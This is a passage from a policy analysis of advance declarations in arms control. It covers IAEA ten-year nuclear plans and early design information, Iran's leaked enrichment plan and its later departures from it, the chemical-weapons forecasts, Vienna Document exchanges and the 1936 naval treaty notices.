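Under the old rule, the IAEA might not have received any design information until March 2036. The modified rule brings the first notice forward by six years and nine months. The ten-year plan adds about another year of warning, but only because the government waited between approving the general plan and deciding to build. If it had done both on the same day, the design information would have been due immediately and the ten-year plan would have added nothing.

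The first notice can be very short. The IAEA's example is "two light water reactors, approximately 700 MW each", which is no more precise than a good entry in a ten-year plan. But the state must then keep adding detail. The questionnaire covers the facility's purpose, capacity, location and general layout, the flow of nuclear material through it and the procedures for accounting for that material. Inspectors can visit from before construction until final decommissioning to compare the building with its design. They can therefore visit the valley once the project reaches this stage, though they could not when it appeared only in a ten-year plan.

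Early notice also lets the IAEA discuss where to put cameras and other equipment while the plant is still being designed, which may cost the operator less than altering the plant later.

When a facility moves from the ten-year plan to early design information, the state updates the old entry to explain the move. A planned mine moves to the declaration on mines when the plan is ready to be implemented. Projects therefore drop out of the ten-year plans just as they become real, so the IAEA has to read the plans together with these later declarations to follow a project from approval to operation.

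Design information has a narrower scope than the ten-year plans, because it covers only reactors, enrichment plants and other facilities for nuclear material. A programme to develop centrifuges without uranium would not require it, although an approved plan for such a programme should appear in the ten-year declaration. However, the duty to give early design information does not depend on the Additional Protocol, so it also applies to states that have only a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

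### Iran and modified Code 3.1

Iran accepted the modified code in 2003. In March 2007 it told the IAEA that it was suspending the modified code and returning to the old version, with the 180-day deadline. The IAEA replied that a state could not change its subsidiary arrangements on its own.

In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Iran argued that it had given notice early, because the plant was still more than 180 days from receiving nuclear material. The IAEA considered the notice late, since Iran should have reported the plant when it decided to build it. An undeclared construction site is itself evidence of a violation under the modified code, but under the old one the IAEA might find the same site and have no breach to report.

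Iran applied the modified code again under the 2015 nuclear agreement, but stopped in February 2021. It had also stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2006, so it did not owe the IAEA a ten-year plan when it disclosed Fordow in 2009. Such a plan would probably not have revealed the site anyway. Iran could have declared that it intended to expand enrichment over the next decade, which was already well known, without naming Fordow or giving the plant's capacity.

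## How detailed have states' submissions been, and did the plans come true?

The IAEA keeps states' declarations confidential, so outsiders cannot read a set of ten-year plans and judge how detailed they are. The Additional Protocol requires the agency to protect the information under strict rules, and some states add penalties. In Britain, the Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000 makes it an offence for the Office for Nuclear Regulation to disclose what operators have told it, except in circumstances the Act lists.

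This makes it hard to test the suspicion that states send vague plans. Nobody appears to have published a survey of ten-year entries. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes mainly from official guidance, a survey on other aspects of the protocol, an American draft that became public by mistake, and the energy plans that governments publish at home.

### What the indirect evidence covers

Rockwood surveyed 20 states and Euratom for the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority about how the protocol had affected them. The survey covered nine topics, including legislation, training, the frequency of inspections and the benefits of joining, but not what states wrote in their declarations. Every participant reported difficulties, especially in the early years, and almost all reported fewer IAEA visits afterwards. Euratom came closest to commenting on the quality of the information, saying that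 it gave Euratom a wider knowledge of nuclear programmes and helped it plan safeguards strategically. But Euratom was describing all the information provided under the protocol, and its member states submit their ten-year plans themselves.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Provision of Information to the IAEA* (2016) collects good practices and lessons from unnamed states. One state hired a university to research its former nuclear weapons programme and attached the results to its first declaration. Another holds weekly meetings every spring and sends staff to each facility to confirm the annual update. Only two short examples concern ten-year plans, and neither quotes what a state declared. According to the first, a state may not know the site or the exact reactor type when it authorises a plan. According to the second, a ministry usually decides the plans, so the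 office responsible for safeguards has to ask for them.

According to the guide, states find the declaration on government-backed research the most confusing, because officials have to judge whether a project is basic science. The same chapter has no warning about vague ten-year plans, which is weak evidence that such plans haven't caused inspectors serious trouble. The evidence is weak because the IAEA wrote the guide to encourage cooperation and had little reason to air complaints. The agency does ask states to send their plans formally instead of mentioning them to an advisory mission or at a technical cooperation meeting, which suggests that some officials had relied on such conversations.

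Of these sources, only the American draft contains a real declaration. In May 2009 President Obama sent Congress the first declaration the United States planned to make under its protocol. In his covering letter, published by the White House, he promised a detailed description of each site, location, facility and activity. Two days after Congress received the 266-page draft, the Government Printing Office put it on its website by mistake. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, investigated. Its report, *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009), covers how the leak happened and whether it did any damage, but not how well officials had written the entries.

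Officials told GAO that most of the nuclear information in the draft was already public, on agency websites or in other documents. They considered the draft sensitive because it brought everything together in one place. Declarations in general can likewise help an analyst by compiling information officially, even if they contain few new facts. But the American draft is a poor guide to what other countries send, because Congress had prohibited it from including classified information or anything of direct national security significance about sites linked to the Departments of Defense and Energy. States without nuclear weapons have no such general exemption.

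### How the IAEA expects a plan to develop

In the guide, the IAEA gives a second example of an imaginary Ruritania, this time with plans for three 900 MW pressurised-water reactors, another kind of light-water reactor. Unlike the IAEA's 2004 example, this one shows how the entry changes over several years.

| Declaration | What Ruritania adds |
|---|---|
| May 2010 | It will select three candidate sites, then choose the site, design and supplier after studies and a public consultation |
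| May 2011 | Two sites are possible; it names the reactor designer and the future operator |
| May 2012 | It names the site and the construction company; large components will arrive from abroad in 2016 |
| May 2014 | The regulator has approved the design; construction will start in January 2017 for one reactor and November 2017 for the others; a domestic firm will make the control rods |
| May 2015 | It has sent the IAEA a first draft of the design questionnaire |
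| May 2016 | It names the place the components will come from and expects them in November |
| May 2017 | Construction of the first reactor began in March, two months late, for technical reasons |

The IAEA accepts that early information "may be very limited and basic". Ruritania's first entry is two sentences long and contains no dates. Ruritania gives no construction date until 2014, so nobody could have called the project late in its first few years. No entry up to 2017 includes a planned date for the station to start producing electricity.

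The later entries are much easier to check. Once Ruritania announces that it will import reactor vessels and steam generators in 2016, analysts can look for the vessels in the exporting country's declarations, because reactor vessels are on the protocol's list of reportable exports. They can also check the control rods against Ruritania's manufacturing declaration, which the 2014 entry refers to. The project stays in the ten-year plans for two years after the first draft questionnaire, which gives analysts more time to follow it.

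Even this model contains mistakes. In May 2016 Ruritania reports that it is building the station, then says that construction will begin the following January. A year later it repeats the January date, then says in the next sentence that work actually started in March. Presumably someone copied the old text and inserted the news. Real officials updating a long declaration every spring probably do the same, so a contradiction in an entry may come from careless editing.

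The example also shows why one entry that is short on detail reveals little about a state's cooperation. Ruritania's 2010 entry had little detail because the government had not yet chosen a site. If the government had sent the same two sentences in 2014, after choosing the site, the builder and the start dates, the IAEA would have had good reason to ask for more.

### Why an entry might be thin

If a state declares only that it "is considering the expansion of nuclear power", the IAEA cannot tell from that sentence alone why the state gave so little detail. The government may have approved nothing more definite, or it may have a detailed plan but believe that one sentence satisfies the guidelines. Companies may control the decisions, or the government may want to keep its intentions private.

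The simplest explanation for most states' brief declarations is that they have little to declare. Of the 137 states with both agreements in force at the end of 2024, only about 20 operated a nuclear power reactor. Others were building or planning their first, and a state without power reactors may still plan a uranium mine or a research reactor. But dozens of states have no fuel cycle to develop, so an empty form from them is complete. Treating every blank or one-line declaration as evasive would therefore greatly overstate how evasive states are.

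Among states that do have plans, the low standard in the guidelines is probably a large part of why entries are short. For a ten-year development plan, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for only the brief statement that the IAEA requests. For private research on enrichment or reprocessing that has a link to a country without nuclear weapons, it asks for up to nine items, including the project number, the sponsor, any foreign partner, the objectives and how far the work has met them, the schedule, and whether the work uses nuclear material. The regulator also says that its declaration should meet the IAEA's expectations without "burdening the United Kingdom with excessive or unnecessary reporting".

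The safeguards official may not know much either, because the plans usually come from another ministry. According to the IAEA, the safeguards office can contact companies itself, let other ministries collect the information, or have those ministries tell companies to report directly. The IAEA recommends legally requiring designers, operators and other companies to provide the necessary information. It also advises the office to search open sources before the first declaration and during updates, so an official may learn about a reactor project from the news.

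The wording of a form from Myanmar, which signed a protocol in 2013, could keep a plan from being declared even if nobody meant to hide it. The form, from the country's atomic energy department (DAE Myanmar, 2018), first asks whether there is a ten-year plan and requests details only if the answer is yes. It also asks about plans approved by the "nuclear regulatory authorities", while the model protocol refers to "appropriate authorities", which the IAEA takes to mean planning bodies. If the energy ministry had approved a reactor programme but the regulator had not yet considered it, someone could truthfully tick "no", and the IAEA would learn nothing about the programme.

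After 2010, the British government decided where new reactors would be allowed, but it could not predict which ones companies would pay for. In July 2011 it published a policy statement listing eight sites as potentially suitable for new nuclear power stations by the end of 2025. Companies had announced plans for up to 16 GW. Toshiba gave up its project at Moorside in 2018, and Hitachi suspended work at Wylfa in 2019 after it failed to agree on financing with the government. At the end of 2025 no new station was operating, and construction was under way only at Hinkley Point and Sizewell. If Britain had given the IAEA firm dates for all eight sites, the added detail would have made its declaration less accurate.

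Deliberate silence is the hardest explanation to document, because a state that succeeds in hiding a plan leaves no public record of it. Iran is a partial example. In November 2009 its government publicly announced that it would build ten more enrichment plants. The IAEA asked for information about them, and its reports over the following years recorded that Iran had given no substantive reply. Iran did not owe the agency a ten-year plan at the time.

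A state that refuses to describe a plan may not have a real one, and this may have been true of Iran. It may have announced the ten plants as a political gesture, after the IAEA's Board had criticised it that same week, and had few details to disclose. When Iran concluded the nuclear agreement of 2015, its declared enrichment plants were still those at Natanz and Fordow.

The evidence best supports the two innocent explanations that apply almost everywhere: the lack of approved plans and the low standard for describing them. Companies' control over decisions matters mainly in countries with private electricity industries. Some governments surely withhold information deliberately, but the public evidence is no basis for estimating how many.

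### Published plans as a substitute

Outsiders have to judge a country's openness by the plans it publishes. The annual Hiroshima Report scores states on nuclear disarmament, non-proliferation and security, and its criteria include transparency in the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Transparency in the Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* argues that a state should be fully transparent about its current activities and future plans to show that it has no intention of developing nuclear weapons. It cites the protocol's requirement that states declare ten-year plans in support.

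Assessors outside the IAEA cannot tell how well a state has met that duty, because they cannot see its declaration. They can give a government credit for publishing a plan, which measures openness. A government could earn that credit with a wildly optimistic plan, while one that had told the IAEA everything in confidence could miss out.

Published plans are more useful for judging accuracy. The clause covers reactor targets that a cabinet has approved and published, so if such a target turned out to be wrong, an honest declaration of it would have been wrong too. Published plans have a bias, because governments also use them to impress voters and attract investors, and officials might be more cautious in a confidential declaration. But the clause requires states to declare approved plans, not forecasts.

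### National targets for 2020

Several governments set nuclear targets for 2020 roughly a decade in advance. The table compares four countries' plans with their actual results at the end of 2020. China appears twice because it changed its target.

| Country | Date of plan | Target for 2020 | Result at the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2007 | 40 GW in operation | About 50 GW |
| China | 2012 | 58 GW in operation | About 50 GW |
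| India | Mid-2000s | 20 GW in operation | 6.8 GW |
| Japan | 2010 | Nine new reactors | None |
| United Arab Emirates | 2009 | Four reactors, 5.6 GW | One reactor connected to the grid, 1.4 GW |

China's result was 25 per cent above its 2007 target and 14 per cent below the one it set in 2012. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, the Chinese government stopped approving new reactors for more than a year and a half, and then allowed them only on the coast. The first reactors of two new foreign designs later ran years late, and the government approved hardly any new projects between 2016 and 2018. An analyst in 2021 who had only one of the two plans could have called the programme a success or a failure, depending on which plan it was. Both plans together show that China kept expanding quickly but had raised its target too far.

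India reached about a third of its target. Because it had tested nuclear weapons outside the NPT, it could buy very little uranium abroad until the main supplier countries made an exception for it in September 2008. Some of its reactors had run below capacity for lack of fuel. A 2010 law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident, which discouraged foreign companies from building the large stations India had counted on. Protests and slow construction caused further delays. India had a military programme during these years, and had tested weapons openly in 1998, but the shortage of power reactors was not a sign of that programme.

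Japan's plan failed most completely. In June 2010, the cabinet approved a plan to build nine new reactors by 2020 and at least fourteen by 2030. The Fukushima accident happened nine months later. By 2020, Japan had finished none of the new reactors. Of the 54 it had in 2010, 33 were still officially operable, and only nine had restarted under the new safety rules.

Japan's plan also shows how an entry can become out of date before the IAEA receives it. The plan was approved in June 2010, so under the protocol it belonged in the update due by 15 May 2011, which describes the position at the end of 2010. On 10 May 2011 Prime Minister Naoto Kan announced that Japan would rethink its energy policy from scratch. Japan's declaration is confidential, but a correct one would have contained a programme the prime minister had abandoned five days before the deadline. Officials could have added a comment,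 but the protocol would not have required them to report the change until May 2012.

The United Arab Emirates had the most specific plan. In December 2009 it ordered four identical reactors from a South Korean consortium, to start between 2017 and 2020. The first did not join the grid until August 2020, partly because the operator needed more time to prepare its staff for a licence. The fourth began commercial operation in September 2024, completing the planned capacity about four years late. Judged only at the end of 2020, the country did worse than India. But its plan would have been the most reliable of the five for a verifier who wanted to know what was being built, because the number, type and site of the reactors all proved correct.

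Four countries are too few to calculate how often nuclear plans fail, and they are well known partly because some of their targets were so ambitious. But they show that a decade is long enough for an accident in another country, a liability law or a late first-of-a-kind reactor to change a programme. Except for China's 2007 target, all the errors were overestimates of future capacity.

### What a missed or vague plan reveals about intent

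If most peaceful programmes fall short, a shortfall hardly helps to identify a dangerous one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 per cent of states with nuclear plans have a hidden weapons programme. Suppose also that 80 per cent of the honest states miss their targets, as do 90 per cent of those with a hidden programme. If the IAEA then learns that a state has missed its targets, the probability that the state has a hidden programme rises only from 2 per cent to about 2.2 per cent.

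An activity that does not belong in the plan can be much more informative than a missing reactor. Suppose 1 per cent of honest states have an unexplained workshop that makes centrifuge parts, and 30 per cent of states with a hidden programme do. Finding such a workshop would raise the probability of a hidden programme from 2 per cent to about 38 per cent. The real percentages are unknown, but the difference between this result and the one for a missing reactor does not depend on the exact figures, because missing reactors are common among honest states and unexplained enrichment equipment is rare.

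A state that misses its plans can be left with nuclear material it produced for them. Japan had its spent fuel reprocessed in Britain and France, and began building a large reprocessing plant at home, because it intended to use the separated plutonium in its reactors. In the late 1990s its power companies planned to have 16 to 18 reactors running on fuel containing plutonium by 2010. By the end of 2020 only four of the restarted reactors had used such fuel. Japan owned about 46 tonnes of separated plutonium, with some 9 tonnes at home and the rest in Britain and France. Counting one significant quantity, 8 kilograms, for each bomb, that was enough for more than 5,700 bombs.

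The old plans offer one explanation for Japan's plutonium stock, which is that the country committed to producing plutonium and then lost most of the reactors that were supposed to consume it. Without those plans, the stock and the idle reactors might suggest that Japan was keeping a military option open. Ten-year declarations from before the accident would support the first explanation, since Japan would have stated the plutonium's purpose before it had a surplus to explain. They could not prove that no politician ever saw the stock as a useful deterrent, because a declared plan records what the authorities approved, and people can have other reasons for supporting it.

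The IAEA can often narrow down why an entry is vague by comparing it with the government's public statements. If the energy ministry has published a site and a start date while the declaration mentions only "new capacity", the state cannot claim that it has approved nothing definite. The agency can ask for the missing details, and the state would reveal no secret by repeating them. A prompt answer would suggest that an official had just copied the minimum from the guidelines. If the state refuses to confirm what its ministers have announced, it may be hiding part of the project, or the project may not have advanced much beyond the announcement. The IAEA would then have to look for orders, contracts and construction to find out which.

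## Have any advance declarations been specific enough to check?

States' ten-year plans normally stay secret once the IAEA has them. In the one exception, a journalist in 2016 obtained the enrichment plan that Iran had prepared for its Additional Protocol declaration, so outsiders can compare the plan with what inspectors later found. Three other agreements have required governments to declare their intentions in advance: the Chemical Weapons Convention for chemical plants, the Vienna Document for armed forces in Europe, and the London Naval Treaty of 1936 for warships.

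### Iran's enrichment plan

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in return for the lifting of sanctions. The text of the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, appears in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015). Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally and to include in its first declaration a long-term plan for enrichment and enrichment research.

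The ten-year plan clause does not oblige a state to follow its plan, but the Iran nuclear deal did oblige Iran to follow the one it submitted. Iran promised to "abide by its voluntary commitments" in the plan, and the IAEA had to confirm each year that the "nature and scope and scale" of Iran's enrichment work matched it. A footnote also allowed the IAEA to show the plan to the other parties. Any of those parties that believed Iran had seriously failed to keep the deal could start a procedure to bring back UN sanctions.

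The plan was "voluntary" mostly in name, and the Additional Protocol provided little more than a way to submit it. Iran and the United States negotiated its contents intensively and all six powers approved them, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016). The IAEA (2016) confirmed that it had received the plan by 16 January 2016, the day the deal took effect, and its later reports always used the version delivered that day. So Iran could not change the plan inspectors checked it against simply by sending a new one each May.

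### The leak

A diplomat gave the plan to the Associated Press in July 2016, and a second diplomat confirmed it was genuine. CBS News published the AP's report as *AP: Confidential document eases Iran nuke constraints*. Two weeks later the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington that had also seen a copy, quoted the plan section by section.

Iran's plan covered thirteen years, three more than the protocol requires. It named centrifuge models, which Iran labels IR-1, IR-2m and so on. The IR-1 is the oldest and slowest. Centrifuges work in cascades, groups of machines connected so that each stage enriches the uranium a little further.

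| Years of the deal | What Iran planned |
|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Enrich with no more than 5,060 IR-1s at Natanz; test IR-4s in cascades of up to 10; accumulate no enriched uranium from research |
| 1 to 8½ | Test IR-6s and IR-8s with uranium, in groups that grow to roughly 20 |
| 8 to 10 | Make up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, without rotors; test up to 30 of each |
| 11 to 13 | Install 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2ms or IR-4s to replace the IR-1s; test one cascade of up to 150 IR-6s and one of up to 84 IR-8s |

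Most of the information in the first three rows was already public, because the deal contained the same limits. The last row was new, and the plan it describes would have more than doubled Iran's enrichment capacity while some other limits of the deal were still in force.

The number of centrifuges, like the number of computer chips, means little unless the model is known. An IR-4 does several times the work of an IR-1, and in 2015 nobody was sure how well the newer models would perform. The drafters therefore used the separative work unit (SWU), which measures the work done in separating uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium. Iran could install 3,500 IR-4s if inspectors found that each achieved 3.6 SWU a year or less, and 2,500 if each achieved 5 or more. Between those values, the number fell in proportion as performance rose.

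Total capacity is about the same at both ends of the range, 12,600 SWU a year (3,500 × 3.6) and 12,500 (2,500 × 5). The IR-2m had reached about 3.7 SWU in cascades, which would have allowed roughly 3,400 machines. But the number allowed stopped falling above 5 SWU. If Iran had improved a machine to 6 SWU, it could still have installed 2,500 of them, for a capacity of 15,000. The Institute pointed out that this rewarded Iran for making its centrifuges spin faster.

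Two other phrases were less exact than the numbers. Iran would install the new machines "beginning in year 11", which could mean the start of the eleventh year, in January 2026, or the end of it, in January 2027. The Associated Press and the Institute both took the later date. The plan also required Iran's centrifuge production to be "consistent" with its needs, but neither the plan nor the deal defined the word. According to the Institute, there were already disagreements with Iran in 2016 over how many spare parts were "consistent" with replacing broken machines.

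Outsiders could nevertheless use the plan to estimate Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. The Institute added up the capacity planned for the end of year 13 and got 14,567 SWU a year, about three times what Iran had in 2016. It therefore divided the existing breakout time of twelve months by three and estimated four months. The Associated Press estimated six months or less. The US State Department disputed the Associated Press report and said that breakout time would come down gradually, partly because Iran could hold only a small stock of enriched uranium until year 15. All three were working from the same planned machines but disagreed about other assumptions. A statement such as "Iran plans to expand enrichment" would have been too vague for these calculations.

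Iran was angry about the leak, and in late July its atomic energy organisation asked the IAEA to review how the agency gave experts access to secret information. The IAEA rejected any suggestion that it had leaked the document, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Requests IAEA Review Security*. The diplomat's copy could have come from elsewhere, since the other parties to the deal also had the plan and the Obama administration had given it to Congress. A plan is harder to keep secret when several governments need to see it than when it goes only to inspectors.

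### What inspectors reported

In November 2016 the IAEA (2016) reported that Iran had conducted its enrichment activities "in line with" the plan. It used the same words two years later, as Iran's state news agency IRNA noted in *IAEA: Iran conducts enrichment activities under JCPOA limitations*. President Trump had withdrawn the United States from the deal in May 2018 and had restored American sanctions by the time of the second report.

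Iran stopped carrying out parts of the deal in May 2019. In November 2020, the IAEA reported in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020) that certain enrichment activities were "not in line" with the plan. Its inspectors had found a cascade of 152 IR-4 centrifuges, where the plan for those years allowed up to 10, and another of 110 IR-6s, where it allowed roughly 20. Both cascades were accumulating enriched uranium, which Iran had said its research would not do.

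The difference was visible without interpreting Iran's intentions, partly because the inspectors had far more access than the Additional Protocol gives them. Under the deal they could enter the enrichment halls at Natanz every day, they monitored stored centrifuges continuously, and some of their instruments and seals reported automatically. With the protocol alone, the IAEA would have had a detailed plan but fewer chances to count machines. It put the cost of applying Iran's protocol and monitoring the deal at 9.2 million euros a year, including 3 million for the protocol.

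The checks did not keep Iran to the plan. Iran told the IAEA about many of the changes, and in January 2020 it announced that its programme was no longer under any operational restrictions. But because the plan contained numbers that inspectors could check, other governments could tell how far Iran had departed from it without relying on their own intelligence or on Iran's account.

Iran told the IAEA in a letter of 15 February 2021 that it would stop applying the Additional Protocol on 23 February (IAEA, 2021). On the same date it stopped applying modified Code 3.1, the rule on early design information, and many of the deal's own monitoring measures. Britain, France and Germany brought about the return of UN sanctions in September 2025, a step that Iran, Russia and China consider invalid. The leaked part of the plan, for years 11 to 13, was never tested. The IAEA's favourable reports covered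 only the first years, for which the limits were public anyway.

### Next year's chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires members to declare certain industrial chemicals open to misuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspects chemical plants. The convention sorts the chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, mustard gas and other chemicals with hardly any peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities.

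Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare what their plants did in the past year and what the plants are expected to do in the next. Under the Schedule 2 rules in the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a state must declare every site where a plant is expected to produce, process or consume more than a threshold amount, which is 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne depending on the chemical. The declaration gives the site's address, the owner, the plant's building number if it has one, its production capacity, the amount of each chemical it is expected to handle, the periods of the year when it will handle them, and the purpose.

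For example, a company might expect to make 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol, a solvent for inks and dyes that is also an ingredient for mustard gas, between March and May 2027. Its government would have to declare this at least 60 days before the new year, so by about 1 November 2026. In April, inspectors could arrive with 48 hours' notice, examine the production records and take samples. A total of 25 tonnes by then would fit the declaration. If the records showed 70 tonnes, the company would have to explain both the extra chemical and where it went.

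In June the company receives an order for another 15 tonnes. The government must declare the additional production at least five days before it starts. By the end of March 2028 it must also report what the plant made during 2027. Inspectors then have a forecast, any additions to it, a final figure and perhaps their own observations for the same plant. An Additional Protocol declaration provides no such final figure for a ten-year plan.

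The duty to report changes covers increases but not decreases. If the company loses a customer and makes 10 tonnes instead of 40, the state does not have to disclose the drop until it reports on the past year. This is sensible for a treaty against chemical weapons, because the danger is unexpected production.

A forecast can also give inspectors the right to visit. They can inspect a Schedule 2 site if a plant there exceeded a higher threshold (ten times the one for declaring) in any of the past three years, or is forecast to exceed it in the next year. A company that plans to make more than 10 tonnes of thiodiglycol next year can therefore be inspected even if it has never made the chemical. An entry in a ten-year nuclear plan does not give the IAEA a right to visit.

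Inspectors visit mainly to confirm that the site makes no Schedule 1 chemical outside the rules, that production levels match the declarations, and that nobody has diverted anything to weapons, rather than to test forecasts. Forecasts help with all three aims because inspectors can use them to arrive while a plant that makes many products is making the one that interests them. They choose sites so that the exact date of an inspection is unpredictable, and no Schedule 2 site has more than two such inspections a year.

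The rules are looser for common chemicals than for dangerous ones. A state must include a plant in its forecast if the plant is expected to make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, but the state gives the amount only as a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. States must submit forecasts at least 90 days before the year begins for the few facilities allowed to make Schedule 1 chemicals, mostly for research or for testing protective equipment (OPCW, 2020).

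### Do governments send the chemical forecasts?

Many states submit their annual forecasts of chemical activities to the OPCW on time. The OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Anticipated Activities* (2025) lists 38 states that met the deadline of 1 November 2025 for their Schedule 2 and 3 forecasts for 2026. Three of them, Latvia, Qatar and Romania, declared that they expected no such activity. The OPCW (2026) reports that 24 states had declared projected Schedule 1 activities for 2026 by the end of March that year, and that three declarations had missed the deadline.

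States are somewhat less punctual with their reports on past years. For 2023, 68 of 88 states (77 per cent) reported on time, in a count that runs to the end of 2024 (OPCW 2025). For 2024, 69 of 83 sent at least part of their declaration on time (OPCW 2025). Inaccurate declarations are harder to notice from outside than late ones, because members can ask for the names and locations of declared Schedule 2 sites but not for the forecast amounts. No public figures appear to show how close forecasts come to actual production.

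Germany, which had warned that it might not know its nuclear industry's plans, appears on the list of 38. It evidently can find out what its chemical companies are planning. This is easier partly because the rule lists the chemicals and sets thresholds in kilograms or tonnes, and partly because a manager usually has a budget for next year's production. National law then makes companies report. The UK government's guide, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), requires an annual forecast from every site that will exceed a Schedule 2 threshold in the coming year. Early American rules made companies file by 3 September, two months before the government's own deadline.

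A declaration's format also affects how easily it can be checked. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) has numbered forms for each kind of declaration and standard codes for a plant's activities, products and production ranges. States can submit everything as structured computer files. The OPCW can then compare a forecast with the same plant's later report almost automatically, whereas an IAEA analyst has to read the free text of a ten-year plan.

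None of this would catch a government that makes chemical weapons at a site it never declares. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and the OPCW spent the following decade finding gaps in Syria's account of its weapons programme. Forecasts from commercial plants were of little use there. They are useful for checking whether a known plant is doing what its owner expected, but a state with a secret plant can send accurate forecasts for all the others.

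### Defence plans in Europe

The Vienna Document is a set of measures to make surprise attacks in Europe less likely. The 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) have promised to follow it, although it is not a legally binding treaty. The current edition, OSCE (2011), calls for two kinds of advance declaration, one on planned weapons deployments and one on defence planning.

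By 15 December each year, a state must declare the major weapons it plans to deploy during the following year. It gives their type and number, whether they will add to existing weapons or replace them, and, whenever possible, how many each unit will receive. If a state declares that a brigade will receive 40 new tanks in place of 30 old ones, other states know what they should later find at the brigade's base. An older edition of the OSCE document makes this information subject to evaluation, meaning foreign officers can visit units in their normal locations to compare what they see with what the state reported. A state has to accept at most fifteen of these visits each year.

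The defence planning exchange extends further into the future. A state describes its defence policy, the planned size and structure of its forces, its training and its major purchases. It also gives its military budget for the coming year and, if it has them, estimates for up to four years after that. The information is due within three months after the national authorities approve the military budget.

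But the right to evaluate does not cover defence planning. Other governments may send questions within two months, and the state should make every effort to answer. If the state replies that it has not yet decided how many brigades it will have in four years, the other governments can do little except ask again next year. Many entries also repeat what the government has already published in its budget and defence white papers.

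Geography also makes on-site checks harder. According to the Wikipedia article *Vienna Document*, every chapter except the one on defence planning applies only within a zone that covers Europe west of the Urals, Central Asia and the surrounding seas. Russia's defence plans cover its whole army, but the document gives foreign officers no right to visit a base in eastern Siberia.

Compliance was reasonably good for many years, at least on paper, but it worsened as relations with Russia deteriorated. The document also requires advance notice of large exercises, and a government could keep to the wording of this rule while revealing little. States must invite observers if an exercise involves at least 13,000 troops. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 for their Zapad exercise in 2017. Western governments believed the real number was several times higher, counting related exercises that Russia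 treated as separate.

Early in 2022, as Russian troops gathered around Ukraine, Latvian officers asked to inspect the Bryansk and Smolensk regions. Russia refused, citing the COVID-19 pandemic, according to another copy of the *Vienna Document* article. Latvia's defence ministry replied that the pandemic had not stopped the military exercise. On 10 February Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania used the Vienna Document to ask Belarus how many troops and tanks were taking part in exercises there. Ukraine asked Russia similar questions and got no answer. The invasion began two weeks later, and in 2023 Russia also stopped supplying its annual military data.

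Russia's yearly plans could have been accurate and still given Ukraine no useful warning of the invasion, because a government can move existing brigades to a border without buying tanks or changing its five-year budget. The refusals were more informative, though they did not prove that Russia was about to attack. A government running a harmless exercise would have had a good reason to show it.

### Four months' notice of a warship

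The naval powers tried advance declarations before the Second World War. Treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 had limited the total tonnage of the largest navies, but they were due to expire at the end of 1936. Japan left the negotiations for a new treaty in January 1936 after failing to secure the right to a fleet as large as those of Britain and the United States. In March, Britain, the United States and France signed a treaty that limited the size and guns of individual ships but not total tonnage. It also required each party to tell the others what it was going to build.

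In the first four months of each year, a government had to declare its building programme for the year, with the number of ships in each category and the calibre of each ship's largest gun. At least four months before laying a ship's keel, it had to provide details including the ship's displacement (in effect, its weight), length, beam, draught, speed, engine power, guns and torpedo tubes. It then reported the date it laid the keel, and the ship's final details within a month of completion. Each January it also reported any important changes to ships under construction.

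A government could not lay a ship's keel until four months after the others had received both the programme and the ship's details. If Britain sent its programme on 1 April 1938 and a cruiser's details on 1 June, it could begin the cruiser on 1 October at the earliest. The wait gave rivals time to respond before construction started, and laying a keel early would itself have been a violation.

The treaty gave nobody the right to inspect a shipyard, so governments relied on naval attachés, photographs, newspapers and published budgets. These sources could show that a battleship existed, and a ship's length and beam are difficult to hide after launch. Displacement is much harder to judge from the quayside because it depends on how deep the hull sits in the water and how much armour the ship carries.

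Germany was not a party, but it made a separate agreement with Britain in 1937 that included similar notices. It told Britain that its new battleships *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz* would displace 35,000 tons, the limit at the time. *Bismarck* displaced about 41,700 tons, or 19 per cent more. Germany had also understated the ship's draught, and some British naval officers concluded that the Germans had designed it for use against the Soviet Union in the shallow Baltic. A vague notice might have done less damage, since the British would have had no precise, false figure to reason from.

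Japan owed the parties no notices. In February 1938 the three governments asked it to confirm that it was not building ships above the treaty's limits, and Japan refused. It had laid the keel of the battleship *Yamato* three months earlier, behind heavy screens, and the finished ship displaced well over 60,000 tons. The three governments did not know how large the *Yamato* would be, but they treated the refusal as grounds to invoke a clause that released them from the limits if an outsider exceeded them. In June 1938 they raised the maximum for a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. Britain suspended its obligations, as the treaty allowed, when it went to war in September 1939.

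The notices between Britain, France and the United States seem to have worked as intended. The system was probably most reliable for these governments, which needed it least because their legislatures debated naval spending in public and none of them expected to fight the others.

### Which features made a declaration checkable?

A short time horizon, named sites, and a duty to report changes seem likely to make declarations easier to check. The table lists these features for each agreement, with the two Vienna Document exchanges on separate rows.

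| Declaration | Horizon | Named sites or units | Duty to report changes | Checks on site | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's enrichment plan | 13 years | Yes | None in the plan; its text was fixed | IAEA, daily if requested | Match reported in 2016 and 2018, mismatch in 2020 |
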